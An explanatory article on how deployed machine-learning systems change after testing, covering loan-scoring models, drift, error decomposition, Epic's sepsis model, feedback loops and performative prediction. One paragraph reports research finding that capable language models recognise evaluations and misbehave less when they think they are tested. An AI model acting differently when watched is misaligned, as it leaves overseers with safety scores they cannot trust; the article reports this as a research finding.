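# Retraining and live adjustment of deployed algorithms: why a system in use differs from the one that was tested

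## What can change in a model after it is released

Retraining a machine-learning system means fitting its model again on newer data and releasing the result. Live adjustment is a broader term for any change to a system in use, including changes that leave the model as it was. Both are routine in software that scores borrowers, ranks posts, flags fraud, supports diagnosis or answers questions. A test describes the system as it was on the day of the test, and the system may have changed by the time someone applies for a loan or opens the app. The data for the next version also come partly from the current version's decisions. For example, a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lent to them.

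### The parts of a loan model

Take a lender that wants to predict which applicants will default within two years. A model is a formula, or a longer procedure, that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which a nonprofit research centre wrote after discussions with US banks, lists the usual facts: payment history, share of available credit in use, length of credit history, mix of accounts and recent applications. A simple model multiplies each fact by a number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default:

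z = b₀ + b₁ × (missed payments) + b₂ × (share of credit used) + b₃ × (years of history)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The numbers b₀ to b₃ are the parameters. In a neural network people usually call them weights, and a large chatbot has billions of them.

The lender collects training data, meaning old loans whose outcomes it knows, and a computer searches for the parameters with the lowest loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. One common version, log loss, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A predicted 5% chance of default gives a loss of 0.05 if the borrower repays and 3.0 if the borrower defaults.

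A flexible model can fit its training data too closely and learn chance patterns that will not recur. Developers therefore keep some loans out of training and use them to test the model. FinRegLab reports that developers typically draw this test set from a different period and use a separate validation set to make design choices.

Two properties of the predictions matter most. The first is discrimination, or how well the model ranks people by risk, which developers often measure by the AUC (area under the curve). Suppose a model is tested on five loans. It gave the two borrowers who defaulted a 25% and a 9% chance of default, and the three who repaid 15%, 5% and 2%. The defaulter has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. As Google's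 *ROC and AUC* explains, the AUC does not depend on the cutoff for approving a loan.

The other property is calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about five in a hundred applicants with a prediction of 5% default. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

Someone still has to set the thresholds that turn a model's predictions into decisions. Lenders often apply them to a points score on which higher means safer. In FinRegLab's example, the lender approves everyone who scores 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600, and looks further into the cases in between. An applicant deals with the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its thresholds and inputs, the surrounding rules, and the staff who handle the middle group.

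### Why operators update

Models are most often changed after release because they become less accurate over time. Huyen (2022), in notes for a Stanford course, describes a company that bought a model to predict demand for groceries. It worked well at first, but a year later it was consistently overestimating demand for some items and underestimating it for others. The inventory team corrected its predictions by hand for a while, then had to stop using it. Drift is a change over time in the data's distribution, which is the pattern of cases and outcomes the data come from. *PDx* (2025), which describes a default-prediction system for digital lenders, cites changing borrower behaviour as the reason for building in continuous monitoring and retraining.

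Operators also update a system because they want it to do something new. A lender may add a product, or try to reach people its old model could not score. FinRegLab cites an estimate that about 12.5% of US adults lacked the data for a score under the most common credit-scoring models as of 2020, and some lenders hope to assess such people from bank-account records. Operators have to weigh these reasons for updating against the expense. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the mistakes an older model will keep making.

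### From locked models to online learning

Locked models change most slowly, because their parameters stay fixed between releases. According to FinRegLab, banks build underwriting models this way, with developers fitting the model to a whole dataset at once and leaving it unchanged until they decide to launch an update. For the update, they add loans whose outcomes have become known since the last version, and they can revise anything, including the inputs and the type of algorithm. Months or years may pass between versions, which gives the bank's validators a fixed model to examine. Version names only roughly indicate which model is running, though. The US lending platform Upstart said in its 2025 annual report that it improves its model throughout the year and only periodically highlights major updates, such as Model 25.

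Scheduled retraining keeps the same inputs and algorithm but refits the parameters to recent data at fixed intervals. Companies retrain quarterly, monthly, weekly or even daily, and Huyen observes that many still choose the interval by gut feeling. Financial institutions refit fraud and marketing models more often than underwriting models, partly because fraudsters keep changing their methods. Many institutions let a refit that stays within preset limits skip the full validation a new model would need.

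A refit can start from scratch or from the model's current parameters. Starting from the current parameters is faster but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases overwrites what the model learned from old ones. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text hosted by the EU, describes a common compromise in which the model is fully refitted every month or year, with small incremental updates in between if something is urgent.

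A monitor can take the place of the calendar. Software tracks the error rate, or statistics on incoming applications, and starts a retraining run when the figure crosses a set level. The data and the parameters involved are the same as before, and the interval now depends on events. That sounds like an obvious improvement. It often was not one in the simulations that Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran on changing streams of cases, with a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. Some of the streams consisted of real loans from the online lender LendingClub, with artificial changes added. For models frozen between retrainings, average accuracy on those loans after the change was:

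| Retraining policy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.4% |
| Statistical drift detector | 69.2% |
| Error-rate trigger | 66.7% |
| None | 48.9% |

The schedule's lead was larger on synthetic data because, when new models went live quickly, the error trigger used up its whole budget reacting to noise before the real change arrived. Triggers did slightly better where conditions switched back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls both schedules and triggers brittle, since a setting that suits one period can cause retraining too often or too rarely in another.

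Online learning updates a model without a separate retraining run. Whenever an outcome arrives, or every few hours, software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the latest cases. With an update after every case, Dasari's model reached 71.5% on the LendingClub streams without any full retraining, and the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. A major limitation for lending is that the simulated model was a simple linear one and received each outcome immediately, whereas a real lender may wait months or years to learn who defaults. FinRegLab notes that banks make little use of online learning for credit decisions because of concerns that they could not manage the risks of a model that keeps changing.

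Some systems, such as coding assistants, never receive a correct answer to learn from, as a credit model does when a loan is repaid. Their operators can instead use reinforcement learning from live use, which turns users' reactions into a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This is not necessarily faster than online learning, but it can be very fast for a large model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours at the coding-tool company Cursor.

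### Changes that leave the parameters alone

An operator can change who gets a loan without refitting anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $4,000 on each default. A loan with default probability p then brings in 1,000 × (1 − p) − 4,000 × p on average, which is positive as long as p is below 20%. The lender refuses everyone above that. Now its own borrowing costs rise, and the gain on a good loan drops to $600. The break-even point falls to 600/4,600, or about 13%, and the lender moves its threshold to match. For a thousand applicants the result looks like this:

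| Predicted default probability | Applicants | Expected defaults | Threshold at 20% | Threshold at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 | 6 | approve | approve |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | approve | approve |
| 9% | 200 | 18 | approve | approve |
| 15% | 120 | 18 | approve | **refuse** |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | refuse | refuse |

Refusals rise from 80 to 200. The expected default rate among approved borrowers falls from 6.2% to 4.9%, as the lender wanted, but if the model is well calibrated, 102 of the 120 newly refused people would have repaid. The model's parameters, predictions and AUC are unchanged, so a test report on it would still be correct.

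Recalibration can affect the same people as a change of threshold. If borrowers begin to default more often than predicted, the lender can correct each prediction, for example by doubling the odds of default, without changing the underlying model. A prediction of 15% becomes 26%, and one of 9% becomes 16.5%. With the threshold back at 20%, the lender refuses the same 120 applicants. FinRegLab reports that some banks periodically issue new tables of odds so that their risk teams can tell when to recalibrate the model or move a threshold.

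Such changes can be large enough for investors to notice. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its models had responded to economic signals by approving fewer people and charging higher interest. An applicant whose file had not changed could therefore have received a different answer in August than in June. Chief executive Dave Girouard said the system was behaving as designed, but later in the call said it was "maybe overreacting". Calibration was evidently part of the problem, because chief technology officer Paul Gu expected changes to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion that it caused. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that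 an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation "confusing".

A model's inputs can also change while the model itself stays fixed. Huyen gives the example of an age field that switches from years to months. Suppose the loan model's parameter for length of credit history is −0.1 per year. Five years of history then contribute −0.5 to the sum z. If a new data supplier reports the same history as 60 months, the contribution becomes −6, and the predicted odds of default shrink by a factor of about 245. This kind of error can go unnoticed because replacing the supplier of an existing input needs no retraining. Adding a new kind of input, such as cash flow through a bank account, does require retraining, because the model has no parameter for it until someone fits one.

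Operators can also change the rules applied alongside the model. A lender might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score, and dropping or tightening that rule changes decisions at once. In a chatbot, many of these rules are in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's words. Editing a sentence in the prompt can change the answers to every user within minutes, without any change to the model's weights.

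### Memory and retrieval in chatbots

Chatbots can seem to learn in the middle of a conversation, which makes it hard to tell what has changed. A chatbot with a memory feature may greet a user by name and recall last week's question because software has stored notes from the earlier chat and placed them in the model's input. With retrieval, the system searches a set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the input. Neither changes the model's weights. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a credit card gets a better score from the loan model even though its parameters are the same.

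The weights of the main commercial chatbots change in separate steps. A company may collect feedback, train a new version on it, evaluate that version and then release it. A user's conversation may well shape a later model, but it does not alter the one that is answering. Continual learning would instead update the weights during use, which could spare users from correcting the same mistake repeatedly. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) reports that continual learning had not reached the most capable models at scale by January 2026, but also that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

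An operator can delete a stored note or document, which ends its influence on later answers unless the text has already gone into training data. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once training has built it into the model's weights.

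## Why a test score stops describing the system in use

A lender that measured its model's error rate before launch may still be quoting the figure two years later. By then different people are applying for loans, and the lender has probably refitted the model. Both changes affect the error rate, and one can raise it while the other lowers it.

### Splitting the change in error

Write R(θ, D) for the error rate of model θ on cases from distribution D. The developers tested model θ₀ on distribution D₀. Today the lender runs model θₜ on applicants from distribution Dₜ. The change in error since the test is R(θₜ, Dₜ) − R(θ₀, D₀). Now subtract and add R(θ₀, Dₜ), the error that the old model would make on today's applicants. The total stays the same, but it falls into two parts:

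R(θₜ, Dₜ) − R(θ₀, D₀) = [R(θ₀, Dₜ) − R(θ₀, D₀)] + [R(θₜ, Dₜ) − R(θ₀, Dₜ)]

The first bracket is the effect of changes in the applicants while the model stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changes in the model while the applicants stay fixed. If an error means a wrong decision, θ has to include the thresholds and rules as well as the parameters.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model had an error rate of 8% at test and would have 14% on today's applicants, while the current version has 10%. Then:

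10% − 8% = (14% − 8%) + (10% − 14%) = 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points

Changes in the world took the old model from 8% to 14%, and the update recovered two thirds of that loss by bringing the figure down to 10%. A lender with a locked model would be at 14%. A manager who saw only the 8% and the 10% might conclude that little had happened. To find the 14% figure, an operator has to run the old model on current cases without acting on its output, which is possible only if somebody saved the model along with the code that prepares its inputs.

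An update can also increase the error. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that the newest version of a model is not guaranteed to be more correct than the last and that adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy. Even an update that reduces the total number of mistakes can harm some people. Per thousand applicants, the old model in the example makes 140 mistakes and the current one makes 100. The update might have corrected 40 mistakes and changed nothing else, or corrected 70 and introduced 30 new ones.

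The split also depends on which change is counted first. If the current version would have made errors on 9% of the original test cases, counting the model change before the change in applicants attributes one percentage point to each, which again adds up to two. Both calculations are correct, but the one that uses the 14% figure is more helpful for deciding whether to release an update, because it compares both models on the people who are applying now.

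A model can do worse on new cases without being out of date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) notes that the cases may have become harder to predict. In a recession, for example, default may depend more on who happens to lose a job, which an application form cannot show. In the invented example, the update recovered four of the six points, so at least four were avoidable. The other two might be unavoidable, or a better update might recover them.

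### Three kinds of drift

Each case has inputs x, such as the facts on a loan application, and an outcome y, such as default. An expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator classified drift by which part of the pattern of inputs and outcomes changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's definitions.

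Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, written P(x). A lender that advertises to students will receive more applications with short credit histories. If the model was already well calibrated for such applicants, it stays calibrated, though its overall error rate may rise because more applicants are now hard to predict. Changes in measuring equipment can do more damage. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast-cancer screening that began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, even though the AI model had not changed. They class this as covariate drift, although the relation between image and diagnosis arguably changed too, since the same tissue now produced different pixel values.

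In target drift, the frequency of the outcome, written P(y), changes. The COVID-19 pandemic changed how often pneumonia occurred, for example. If defaults rise from 5% to 10% of loans while defaulters and repayers each look the same as before, the model still ranks people equally well, so its AUC does not change. But its predicted probabilities are now too low, and the lender has to multiply the predicted odds by about 2.1 to recalibrate them.

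Concept drift changes the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x), so the same file implies a different risk. For example, when guidelines change, a doctor may record a different diagnosis for the same blood-sugar result. Concept drift can damage both ranking and calibration, and correcting the model for it requires new outcomes or a new rule. Rotalinti and colleagues also count a change of decision threshold as concept drift, but the split above groups it with changes to the model because the operator makes it.

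These kinds of drift often occur together. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity whose diagnosis with a rare condition leads more people to see a doctor about it. This changes both the mix of patients and how often doctors diagnose the condition. An operator therefore cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which kind of drift caused it, and may need to look at inputs and outcomes separately before choosing a remedy.

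### How quickly unchanged models lose accuracy

If nobody changes the model, any true change in its error must come from changes in the world. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to measure this in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired each of 32 datasets with four standard types of model, making 128 pairs. For each pair they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each time picking a random launch date, training the model on the preceding year of data, and testing it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at launch, so a ratio of 2 meant that the error had doubled.

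Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after about a year, but a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. That seems too strong, because a frozen model's expected error cannot change unless the distribution does. Their results fit a narrower claim, that the same modest drift can badly degrade one model and barely affect another. *Drift Happens* (2026) offers a possible reason. It compared types of neural network in three areas with long records and found that the features that most improved accuracy in the training period were also the first to stop working.

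None of the 128 pairs was a deployed product, so the 91% is not a failure rate for deployed products. The pairs were also far from independent, since 15 of the datasets covered flight delays at US airports and 11 covered share prices. Vela and colleagues did not state the minimum loss that counted as degradation. Some of the losses may also be specific to the task. A random forest, one of the four model types, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest one in that data. This limit is not a problem when predicting a default probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. On the other hand, the researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes, which real products sometimes face.

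Field evidence is scarcer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. The models and thresholds did not change. The table gives the AUC and the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC: validation | Months 0–5 | Later | Slope: validation | Months 0–5 | Later |
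|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

For the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within six months while the AUC barely changed, so someone watching only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. The diagnostic system lost little ranking ability, and the scan-based one lost the most. Worsening calibration was linked more to missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than to changes in patients' demographics. These are associations from four systems, and some of the early decline may reflect overly optimistic validation results rather than drift.

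Other studies find much less decline, at least in how well models rank patients by risk. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on single years of data from Hong Kong's public hospitals and tested them on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* describes a Catalan model that predicts which patients with depression will later receive a bipolar diagnosis. On a measure closely related to the AUC, it scored 0.747 for patients from 2010–2015 and 0.741 for those from 2016–2019.

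A model can still rank people well when its predicted probabilities are poor. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later US health surveys. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were only 79% as many cases as it predicted. According to *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, a model of who would complete online therapy kept its modest ranking ability in later years but predicted too many completions. A second model, for early dropout, got worse at ranking as well. The Hong Kong, Catalan and tooth-loss studies all used historical records or surveys, so they show how far old patterns still held, but not the effects of missing inputs and software changes in a live system.

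### When the original score was wrong

The calculation so far has treated the tested error as correct, but developers only have an estimate of it. If the old model's true error at launch was 11% rather than the reported 8%, changes in the world caused three points of the apparent six-point rise, and the other three were there from the start. Developers can't distinguish an underestimate at launch from drift by comparing the launch report with today's results.

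A test score often fails to describe the system in use because the test sample was unrepresentative. Developers of medical tools often add extra cases of a disease to a test set, because a random sample would contain too few. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) accepts such sets for measuring discrimination but warns that their predictive values may not carry over to practice. If a model detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, 90% of its positive results are right when half the patients in the test set are ill. In a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, about 16% of the same model's positive results are right.

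The test score also depends on how developers split their data. If they pool records from several years and split them at random, the model trains on some of the most recent cases and is tested on others from the same months. In use, it will face only later cases. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for detecting changes in datasets, warns that such splits can overestimate robustness when data change gradually.

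Large language models can also behave differently when they detect a test, which a credit formula cannot do. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that the most capable models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, for instance because the scenario is contrived. The written reasoning of some models includes statements that they are probably being tested, and in some experiments the models misbehaved less when it did. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, bad behaviour sometimes became more common. A good safety score may therefore describe only how the model acts on inputs that look like tests, and more test cases of the same kind will not help.

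Leaked information is a more common fault, in which the inputs already contain part of the answer. It affected one of the most widely used medical models in the United States, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. The model warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a validation study published in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model produced alerts for almost one in five patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

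The main explanation for this is how Epic measured the model, though it looks like the model had decayed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used definitions closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition that was not clinically meaningful.

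The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could pick up a doctor's suspicion and return it as a prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the same model three times and changed only which of its predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
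|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since predictions made early in a stay are also based on less data. But the model performed this poorly before the doctor had acted, which is when a warning is most useful.

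Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

### What happened to the Epic model

Within weeks, the first wave of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients the model was scoring. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

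The increase in alerts does not show that the model failed, because the researchers did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a higher share of alerts may have been correct. Either way, nurses had more work, because staff who had organised their response around 950 alerts a day now had to handle over 1,300. Many of these alerts were for patients with a viral disease that the usual sepsis procedures might not suit.

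In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different type of algorithm and can be tuned to a hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version set off the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients, so the comparison directly measures the change in the model. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

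The change in the world since 2021 is harder to measure. The old version's scores in the new study are higher than the 0.63 from Michigan, but the new study defined sepsis differently and used mostly other hospitals, so the model may not have improved at all. Counting every prediction separately, rather than each patient once, lowers the new version's AUC over the whole hospital stay to between 0.72 and 0.83.

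A hospital cannot rely on the national figures for its own system either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the updated version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

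Only the new version could influence doctors, which weakens the comparison. Under the study's definition, a patient had sepsis only if someone had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore increase its own chance of being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

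The split between world and model cannot settle such questions, because Dₜ is the distribution of today's cases, whatever produced it. If sepsis alerts led doctors to treat patients so early that fewer of them developed the condition, the old model's warnings would look like false alarms, and its error on today's patients would rise just as it would if the patients had changed by themselves. In the loan example, the six points could come from a recession, or partly from the lender's decisions, if the high interest rates it charged people with poor scores pushed some into default. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so to separate them the lender would need to know what would have happened to the same borrowers under different decisions.

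## When predictions change what they predict

When a lender's high interest rates push borrowers with poor scores into default, the scoring model's predictions look correct, and the defaults go into the training data for its next version. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data that its operator later uses to judge or retrain it. Researchers can state quite precisely the conditions under which repeated retraining in such a loop stabilizes, but it is much harder to tell whether a real lender or video site meets them.

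### Where a loop can close

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by what a decision affects. They found five types, and lending can have all of them:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward for a decision | People in a group with many refusals stop applying |
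| Individual | The person | Getting a loan, or being refused one, changes someone's real ability to repay |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | What happens after the decision | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | The data for the next version | The lender sees repayment only from people it lent to |

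*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) checked the same five types against 27 papers, many of them about fairness, and found that no other types were needed.

The type of loop determines what is wrong with the data. Speech assistants, for example, work less well for non-native speakers. If those users give up, the developers receive recordings mainly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for everyone else. The remedy is to collect speech from the people who left. More data would not help a lender whose interest rates cause defaults. Its records may represent its borrowers accurately, but the recorded defaults are partly a result of the rates it charged.

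People also deliberately change their behavior in response to models. A credit applicant might open several credit lines to improve a score without becoming more able to repay. A student might study harder to meet a college's published admission rule and learn more as a result. Pagan and colleagues call both responses adversarial, though only the credit applicant is gaming the system.

### A distribution that depends on the model

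In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself, because people would act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, recount the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the prediction and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome never jumps as the prediction gradually rises, then at least one prediction comes true after publication. This is because the outcome is at least as high as a prediction of 0 and at most as high as a prediction of 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

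Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They replaced the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that an operator meets after deploying the model with parameters θ. If R(θ, D) now stands for the average loss of model θ on distribution D, the loss that matters after release is:

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ))

They call this the performative risk. The parameters appear in it twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best model for them:

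θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes R(θ, D(θₜ))

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment. Stable and optimal models are usually different.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a hypothetical video site where half of the videos are popular and half are unpopular. The site's model predicts a click rate of 50% plus θ for popular videos and 50% minus θ for unpopular ones. If it predicted 50% for everything, viewers would click on 60% of the popular videos they saw and 40% of the unpopular ones. But the site promotes videos with high predictions, so each point by which a prediction differs from 50% shifts the true click rate by 0.3 points in the same direction.

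A model trained on data from before any promotion predicts a 60% click rate for popular videos. After its release, the true rate is 63%. The retrained model predicts 63%, and the rate becomes 63.9%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 64.3%. At that value the prediction equals the click rate, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

That model is stable, but the optimal one predicts 75%:

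| Model being scored | Prediction for popular videos | True click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model, live | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal model, live | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |
| Optimal model, run silently while the stable one is live | 75% | 64.3% | 0.241 |

The optimal model is badly calibrated, but its loss is lower because its exaggerated predictions make viewers' clicks more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting current conditions better. "Optimal" only means that the model has the lowest loss, and it is doubtful whether anybody should want such a model. A lender, for example, could in principle lower its model's loss by making borrowers it had rated as risky more certain to default.

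The last row of the table applies to running a model silently on current cases, as in the earlier comparison of an old and a new loan model. Such a test measures the model's loss on data that another model helped to produce. The old loan model's 14% error rate on today's applicants may therefore differ from the rate the lender would see if the old model were still making the decisions.

### Why retraining can settle

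Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under three assumptions. Their proof treats the data as unlimited, so sampling noise plays no part.

- The loss is smooth. If the data change by a small amount, the slope of the loss at any given parameters changes by at most S times that amount.
- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least C, so it has a single clear minimum.
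- The data have limited sensitivity to the model. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is smaller than C/S, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

This happens because each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Take two models whose parameters differ by one unit. After deployment, their data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most εS. The slope on the first model's data is zero at the best parameters for that data. At the same point, the slope on the second model's data can be as large as εS. But that slope rises by at least C for each unit of distance from the lowest point of the loss, so the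 lowest point is at most εS/C away. Retraining therefore shrinks a gap of one unit to at most εS/C, which is less than one. Mathematicians call such a step a contraction.

If one of the two models is the stable one, retraining doesn't change it, so the live model must move towards it. In the video example the factor is 0.3, so the gap to the stable prediction shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.3 and then to 0.4. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds of retraining would reduce any gap about a thousandfold.

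Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is missing. If the loss is a straight line rather than a bowl, the parameters can swing between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data, because a straight line has its minimum at one end of the allowed range and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end.

A jump in the data can cause similar trouble. Suppose a navigation service predicts congestion on a road, from 0 for clear to 1 for jammed. If it predicts more than 0.5, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they take it and jam it. A service that retrains on only the latest day's traffic will alternate between predicting 0 and 1, and no prediction it could make would come true. The argument from 1954 fails here because the outcome jumps when the prediction passes 0.5.

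When a stable model exists, Perdomo and colleagues also bound its distance from an optimal one. If changing the data by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the parameters of the two models differ by at most 2Lε/C, so the models are close when influence is weak. But influence can be weak enough for convergence and still too strong for this bound to be of much use. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε is between half the limit for convergence and the full limit, and retraining converges to a model with the highest performative risk instead of the lowest.

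### A signal that does not depend on the model

The convergence theorem treats the model's influence as a disturbance that must be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers the case where the influence may be larger than everything else. For example, a site might predict how long people will watch each video and give more prominence to videos with high predictions. Watch time then depends partly on the video, such as its quality, and partly on the prediction. Hardt writes the average outcome as αf* + βf, where f* is the stable signal, α is its strength, f is the current prediction and β is the strength of the model's influence.

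Retraining with squared error gives the rule:

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

The number δ is a penalty on large predictions, which the developers choose. Without a penalty, the new prediction is just the average watch time under the old one. The table starts from a prediction of 0, with α and f* both equal to 1:

| Retraining | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
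| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 | 1.37 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so predictions settle if that factor is between −1 and 1. When β is 1 and there is no penalty (δ = 0), no fixed point exists, and the prediction in this example rises by 1 with each retraining.

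The penalty stops the runaway growth but leaves the predictions wrong. In the last column, the model settles at a prediction of 2, while the actual watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. The model keeps predicting half the actual watch time however often the developers retrain it. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers only the direction of the signal, meaning the ranking. A video with half the quality would settle at a prediction of 1 and a watch time of 2, so the better video still ranks first. That may be good enough for ordering a list of videos, but a lender that sets interest rates from default probabilities needs those probabilities to be accurate.

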